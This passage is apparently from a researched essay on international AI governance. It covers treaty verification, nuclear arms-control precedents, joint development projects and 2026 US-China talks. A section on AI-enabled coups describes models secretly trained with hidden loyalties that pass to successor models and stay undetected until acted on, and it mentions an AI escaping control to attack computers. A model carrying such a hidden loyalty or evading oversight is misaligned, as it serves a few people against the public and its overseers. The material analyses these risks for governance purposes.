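Alexander gives several reasons not to go more slowly. Treaties tend to collapse, other dangers continue in the meantime, and a country might secretly train a dangerous model on the 1.5% of chips that nobody found. A training run that would take two months on all of a country's chips would take 11 years on the hidden 1.5%. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a hidden project that started two years into the agreement would take only about 15 months.

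Better algorithms are therefore a serious threat to Plan A, which tries to slow research into them but also requires researchers to publish their ideas. *AI 2040* (2026) quotes a part of the scenario in which researchers discover how to let models keep learning after release. Companies around the world notice at once, and anyone running a hidden project would too.

A critic in the online discussion wants such research kept secret, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments could then secretly run any dangerous algorithm the laboratories discovered. The AI Futures Project member added that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy would still keep a discovery from smaller countries and criminals, so the choice depends partly on whether the main danger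 is a superpower that cheats or someone outside the agreement.

### How inspectors could check compliance

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two tasks for inspectors. They need to confirm that the computing jobs a country declares are what it says they are, and that it isn't running others in secret. The analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for months.

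The first step is to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find data centres with 10,000 or more H100s, because these are large and use a lot of electricity. They aren't sure whether agencies can find sites with 1,000, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sales records can help, since only a few companies make advanced chips, but inspectors can't use them to find smuggled chips.

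*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares physical inspections with location checks built into chips. Inspections could start immediately, but they require access to the data centres. With a built-in check, a chip answers a signal from a computer in a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. A cheater who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

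Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, any one of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been running | Owners or suppliers could tamper with them, and some older chips would need replacing |
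| Devices that read data passing between chips | Whether the data fits the declared job | Both countries have to trust the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared jobs explain all the activity | A cheater could pad the declared jobs |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and secret research | A small, loyal team may have none |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | People can lie |
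| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites and secret research | Other countries may not be able to check the evidence |

The sensors work best when combined with repeat runs. Suppose a company says that 10,000 chips are answering customers' questions, and the power meters show 10,000 busy chips. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the declared work on computers that both countries trust, and find that all the declared work would need only 7,000 chips. The company then has to explain what the other 3,000 are doing.

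If each layer independently had a 50% chance of catching a cheater, all six would miss a cheater only 1.6% of the time. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The other three could start much sooner, but on the same assumption all three would miss 12.5% of cheaters. They could also fail together, because a few loyal researchers at a military base are unlikely to inform on one another or give anything away in an interview.

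Engineers have begun to build the technical layers of verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which reruns work from a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. This is a much smaller scale than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. The AI Futures Project thinks usable equipment is one or two years away, while Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip security features that could withstand attacks by a government. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that countries could add to the chips they already have.

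Algorithmic research is the biggest gap in monitoring because chip inspections can't detect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly interview these people and keep track of their jobs, but they could hardly do the same for the 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences. A small group with a new approach might also need only ordinary computers.

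Inspectors could notice the large experiments that many ideas need, but they would probably miss small ones. Each run in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests used a single H100, and the MIRI draft allows anyone to own 16 H100s without monitoring.

Developers could also train one model across many small clusters. If they found an efficient way to do this, 63 clusters of 16 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, which is why the draft bans research into this kind of training.

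### What Trump and Xi have agreed

According to CBS News, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI and set up an AI safety channel that the two countries could use when an incident occurs. They didn't agree to any limits on development.

They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two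 countries, which covered only nuclear weapons, but compliance would be hard to check. Harack (2025) warns in *Verification for International AI Governance* that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the United States and China to address security risks together, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back. Three days before the two leaders met, the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disputes that remained unresolved.

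These steps come early on the path that Scher and colleagues outline towards their proposed treaty. The path begins with joint declarations and a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Countries then set up secure communication channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only later limit training. The safety channel could still be valuable, because each country could use it to explain that an AI attacking the other's computers has escaped its control. But neither government has said that it would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and neither can yet check what the other is doing.

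### What nuclear arms control can teach

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and could inspect any country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. It was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

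The order of concessions would also be a problem for an AI agreement. An agreement that left the United States ahead while China submitted to inspections would look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union. Under Plan A, both countries would open their data centres and raise the ceiling together. The MIRI draft lets the two main powers keep their vetoes, which makes it easier for them to accept but harder to enforce against them.

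Later agreements did better, often by starting with what countries could check. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Under START I, signed in 1991, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's sites hundreds of times, and each country removed thousands of warheads from service. But negotiating START I took nine years, on and off, and AI developers may build superintelligence in less time than that.

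The inspection system for civil nuclear power is also encouraging. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and China accepts some of its inspections. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests that this could be a model for AI, but warns that Chinese regulators often lack the independence or power to enforce even national law.

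The comparison with nuclear arms control works best for chips, which, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to make. It works badly for algorithms, which anyone can copy. For algorithms, the 1972 ban on biological weapons is a closer parallel, because a small laboratory can do dangerous work that looks like ordinary medicine. That treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it. The West learned how large the programme was only when a scientist defected in 1989. Whistleblowers can expose a secret programme, but this may take many years.

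Nuclear agreements could also tolerate some cheating. A country with thousands of warheads had little to fear from a rival that hid ten, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though four countries acquired nuclear weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think an AI treaty could not survive one such failure. If they are right, an AI treaty needs much better verification than nuclear agreements did, but the available methods are less mature.

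### The case against a treaty

Mowshowitz says the most common objection to Plan A is that superintelligence isn't coming soon, so nobody should make sacrifices to prevent it. This is a stronger argument against the MIRI draft than against Plan A, because the draft would restrict ordinary models from the first day. Plan A's ceiling would matter less if progress were slow, although countries would still have to pay for the inspections.

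Critics also expect cheating. *Executive summary*, a guide to Plan A by the blogger hardlyworking1, reports that the plan's authors think a secret Chinese project would almost certainly fail if the checks worked as planned, and that companies already develop AI in secret. This reply is fair but incomplete. A country that trusted a faulty agreement might slow down and be caught unprepared, whereas a country without an agreement at least knows that it has to keep up with its rivals.

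The powers needed to enforce an agreement could be abused. Alexander compares chip regulation to long-standing rules for everyday products. That comparison is reasonable for Plan A's rules about factories and data centres, but it doesn't cover interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs or banning them from publishing. An American law already makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. The ability to stop another country's chips would also be a powerful weapon in a crisis over Taiwan. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

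Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that letting a few people control a superintelligence would be worse. That is probably true if superintelligence is near. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, worries that Plan A overlooks how AI could strengthen the Chinese party-state at home. He also doubts that an American president could quickly take control of the laboratories and commit the country for ten years. Two or three presidential elections would fall in that time, and a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

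An agreement would also delay the benefits of AI. If AI would prevent one death in ten, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point to save as many lives as it lost, and a 30-year ban would have to reduce it by a little over two points. Advocates of both plans expect much larger reductions. Both plans would preserve some of the benefits, since the MIRI draft allows specialised medical AI and Plan A allows much more.

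A temporary halt could become permanent. Under the MIRI draft, the rules can change only if the United States and China both agree, so either could keep the ban in place forever. The limits could instead expire unless both countries renewed them, but then either could end the agreement by not renewing it. An expiry date seems better for people who mainly fear losing the benefits of AI, and worse for those who think superintelligence would kill everyone.

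History suggests that an AI agreement is more likely to collapse than to last permanently. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If an AI agreement collapsed after ten years, the overhang could make a new race faster than the one the agreement had interrupted. Limits on chip production, which the MIRI draft permits, would reduce this danger.

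## One joint project or many separate developers

A treaty that only restricts AI doesn't settle who will build superintelligence once the limits are lifted. Companies or governments could also merge their efforts. In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more time and money for safety, make war over the technology less likely and let researchers share ideas about controlling it. He also expected collaborators to share the gains more widely.

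That last point reflects what he called the common good principle: people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He wanted developers to commit to it early. For example, a company could promise to share any profits above a trillion dollars a year with everyone in the world. If it has a 0.1% chance of earning a trillion more than that in some future year, the promise's expected cost is a billion dollars. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is 100 billion, so the promise was much cheaper in 2014 than it is now.

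Even a winner who decided to share only after winning could give everyone a great deal and still keep almost everything. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines someone who ends up with 1,000 galaxies and gives away 0.1% of them. That one galaxy has very roughly 100 billion stars, enough for about ten solar systems for each person now alive. Anyone who mainly wants health, comfort and a long life would have far more than enough.

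The argument is weaker for those who care about having more than others. A government that fears military domination wants to be at least as strong as its rival, and ten solar systems per citizen wouldn't reassure it. Bostrom also doubts that such distant wealth would comfort anyone during a race, whereas shares that people already own might. Sharing the gains requires giving up much less than sharing control, and proposals for joint projects differ most over control.

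### Five ways to organise the work

| Design | Who takes part | Who controls it | Who pays | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National crash programme | One country | Its government | Taxpayers | Mainly its citizens |
| International laboratory | Many governments | Member states, often with one vote each | Member states | Member states, and others if they agree to share |
| Satellite-style consortium | A few allies, then others | Member states, with votes based on investment | Investors, mostly governments | Investors and countries that agree not to compete |
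| Open Global Investment | One or more companies with shareholders worldwide | Shareholders and directors, under the host country's laws | Private and public investors | Shareholders, customers and governments that tax them |
| Several regulated companies | Competing companies | Their owners, under government rules | Mostly private investors | Owners, customers and governments that tax them |

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI. Such a programme would end the race between American companies and have the government's best security. But Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population, and Bostrom points out that everyone else would have no ownership or vote. Americans might not have much say either, since in Congress, only a handful of leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project.

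An international laboratory could be fairer. The usual model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income. Bostrom thinks rival powers might find this more acceptable than an American project. However, CERN's physicists publish their results, whereas an AI laboratory would have to keep dangerous models secret while employing staff from all over the world. In 2014, Bostrom suggested that researchers could live in isolation and communicate with outsiders through a single monitored channel, conditions that many of the best researchers would surely refuse.

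In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose a more commercial precedent. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members invested money and received returns, satellite service and access to the technology, while private contractors did the engineering. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European countries had to agree. (For a few decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days.)

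The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It negotiated with a small group of allies and left the permanent terms for later, so the first agreement took only two years. The allies benefited from waiting, because the permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40% in 1973.

MacAskill applies this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to chip production. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than any that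 would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that in return for a lead long enough to allow pauses.

The United States would own 52% of the project and decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Only countries could vote, although companies could buy some of the 23% of shares on general sale. If companies bought all of those shares and they were excluded from the vote count, the United States would have about 68% of the votes. It could then reach two-thirds alone, and only the founders could block it.

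China could join later, or receive benefits in return for not training frontier models. The plan reserves 10% of the shares for countries that behave well, with half divided equally and half by population. China's portion would be about 1%, which could be worth an enormous amount of money but is a poor offer to a government that wants to be America's equal. The Soviet Union never joined Intelsat, and set up a rival system in 1971. That system stayed small and did no harm, but even a small rival AGI project could be dangerous.

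Bostrom's Open Global Investment model needs no treaty. AI companies would stay private but sell shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide, including rival ones. One country might be able to own up to 20%. The host government could still regulate a company or stop it from training more advanced models, but it would promise not to nationalise it or single it out for punitive taxes. Chinese officials who owned part of an American company would have somewhat less reason to race against or sabotage it. In a preamble to the forum version, Bostrom calls his proposal "basically the status quo" and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction.

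He argues that it would also be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He puts it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and 0.96 for an American project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. But the first figure covers all shares, and founders and early investors own a much larger part of the AI companies than of the whole stock market.

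Control could be even more concentrated than ownership. To illustrate how voting might work, Bostrom describes three classes of share with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 89% of the shares had one vote, 10% had ten and 1% had a thousand, the owners of that 1% would have 84% of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread, but ordinary company law, on which his model relies, doesn't require it.

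The model also depends on a government leaving a company alone just as that company becomes the most valuable and powerful in the world. Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries and having them shut down unless enough governments keep sending a coded signal. A president who seized the company would then risk getting much less than he wanted.

### Whether Western developers should merge

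Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several and finds it very unclear which is better. A merger would end the race between Western companies, and in the basic race model fewer teams usually means less danger. But regulation could also restrain the companies, and a merger would end their competition to look responsible.

A joint project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining all Western chips might lengthen it and allow a longer pause. But China might combine its own projects in response, and bureaucracy could slow the American one. Politicians who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause at the crucial moment.

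A single project has fewer systems to secure and can use the government's best defences, but it is a more tempting target for theft. Forethought thinks merging developers into one project is more likely to keep models away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would then have a stronger motive.

Forethought tentatively opposes merging developers into a single project, because it would concentrate too much power. No Western rival would have the expertise to expose its misconduct. It would have no commercial need to sell its best AI, so everyone else would be weaker. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several companies could.

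This verdict depends heavily on how likely misalignment is, which Forethought puts at below 10%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging projects cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a quarter but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%. If the AI risk starts at 8%, the chance of avoiding both falls from 90% to 88%, so merging is a mistake. If it starts at 40%, the chance rises from 59% to 66%. Merging breaks even at a starting AI risk of about 15%, or lower for people who think a dictatorship is less bad than extinction.

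Some people favour planning for a single project because they think one is inevitable. Training may become too expensive for more than one developer, or the leader may pull far ahead by using AI to do AI research. Forethought replies that two developers can both survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of building AGI. Governments could also make the leader sell its rivals any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, this rule would limit the leader's advantage to about 20 months, or two months if progress were ten times as fast. The drawback is that more developers would have very capable models.

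One compromise between a single project and several is a central body that could train the most capable models and test their safety, then let private companies adapt them and compete for customers. This would end the race to train models without creating a monopoly in sales. But the central body's staff would still have the strongest models before anyone else.

### How a few people could seize power

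*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that control of advanced AI could be dangerous because AI could replace the people a coup now depends on. Plotters today need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Plotters would not need anyone's consent if AI systems could fly the drones, run the ministries and monitor opponents.

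A plot with fewer accomplices is also less likely to leak. Suppose each person in a plot has a 5% chance of exposing it. A plot with 100 people would stay secret less than 1% of the time, but one with five people would stay secret 77% of the time.

This could happen in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him, and the model could pass this loyalty on to the successors it helped build. If the armed forces later used those models, he would control the armed forces. A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. This need not look like a traditional coup, because an elected leader could use the same tools to weaken courts and opponents gradually.

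A developer with a large lead would have the best opportunity to seize power. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the first project to build superintelligence might be able to raise its own army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. This scenario is speculative, as Forethought says, and assumes extremely fast progress.

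Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers can train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own leaders. They can keep records of how staff use the best models, and let outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties. They can also give the same capabilities to several independent bodies, such as a legislature and the courts, so that no group has them alone. Governments can buy military AI from more than one supplier and forbid any single official to command too much of it.

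These safeguards all have limits. Whoever controls training can remove a model's refusal or keep a private copy without it. No test reliably detects a hidden loyalty, because the model may behave perfectly until it has reason to act on that loyalty. A model trained to obey the law would struggle if a president claimed emergency powers and the courts hadn't yet ruled, since it would have to decide for itself who the lawful government was.

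Forethought adds that a monopoly's safeguards last only as long as its leaders choose to keep them. Competing companies have to sell good products and can expose one another's misconduct, whether or not their leaders are public-spirited. But having many developers gives only partial protection, since one could still pull far ahead or all of them could supply AI to the same president.

An international project has another kind of check because each member has reason to fear the others. Under MacAskill's plan, the leaders of all nine founding countries could switch off the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. The plan includes these measures mainly because half the data centres would be in the United States, which could try to seize them. They would be useful only if American engineers couldn't bypass them.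 If any leader could use the switch alone, that leader could also blackmail the rest, so Bostrom's system, which requires several countries to act together, seems safer.

### The dangers of many developers

If developers stay separate, they keep racing each other, which pressures them to cut corners. Safety also varies between companies, because even the best alignment team protects only the models it works on. A joint project can apply one standard to everything it builds.

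How much the number of developers matters depends on whether a safe AI can stop a dangerous one. Suppose each developer's superintelligence has a 20% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. If a single misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, the risk with three developers is 49%. If any aligned system can contain the rest, the risk is 0.8%, because all three would have to be misaligned. A single project would carry a 20% risk in either case. In reality, companies use similar methods and would often make the same mistakes, so the risk with three developers would be lower than 49% in the first case and higher than 0.8% in the second.

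More developers also give criminals more models to choose from. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a virus needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. A single project could set one policy for everybody, but it would also decide what honest scientists and businesses were allowed to do.

Bostrom and colleagues add a reason to want one very powerful actor, which could step in if someone invented a cheap doomsday device. They also worry that countries competing for business would drop any rules protecting digital workers from mistreatment. Both arguments assume that the powerful actor would use its position well, but the same position would let a dictator rule indefinitely.

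### Moves towards public ownership in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump said that the US government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Anthropic was not taking part.

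In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or roughly $125 for each American.

A 5% stake would share a little of the gains without merging any projects or giving the public much control, and people in other countries would get nothing. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes it as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone, and questions how the money would reach the public. Owning shares could also make a government reluctant to slow AI down, though at 5% this effect should be small. If a law slowing AI development cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would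 lose about $4 billion, which is trivial for the US budget. With a 50% stake, it would lose ten times as much, and officials might start to consider the value of the government's shares when deciding whether to slow AI down.

People outside government disagree about full nationalisation. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against political control and public ownership, and says that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands for government control.

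Anthropic's stock market flotation in November was a step towards Open Global Investment, since many more people can now own part of a leading developer. The White House Accord, by contrast, left the companies separate. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and assist it if that project came close to AGI first, but OpenAI is still competing.

An international project looks even further away, because the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. Intelsat's founders were allies, and they still needed two years to reach their first agreement. At that pace, negotiations starting today would finish in December 2028, at least a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers.
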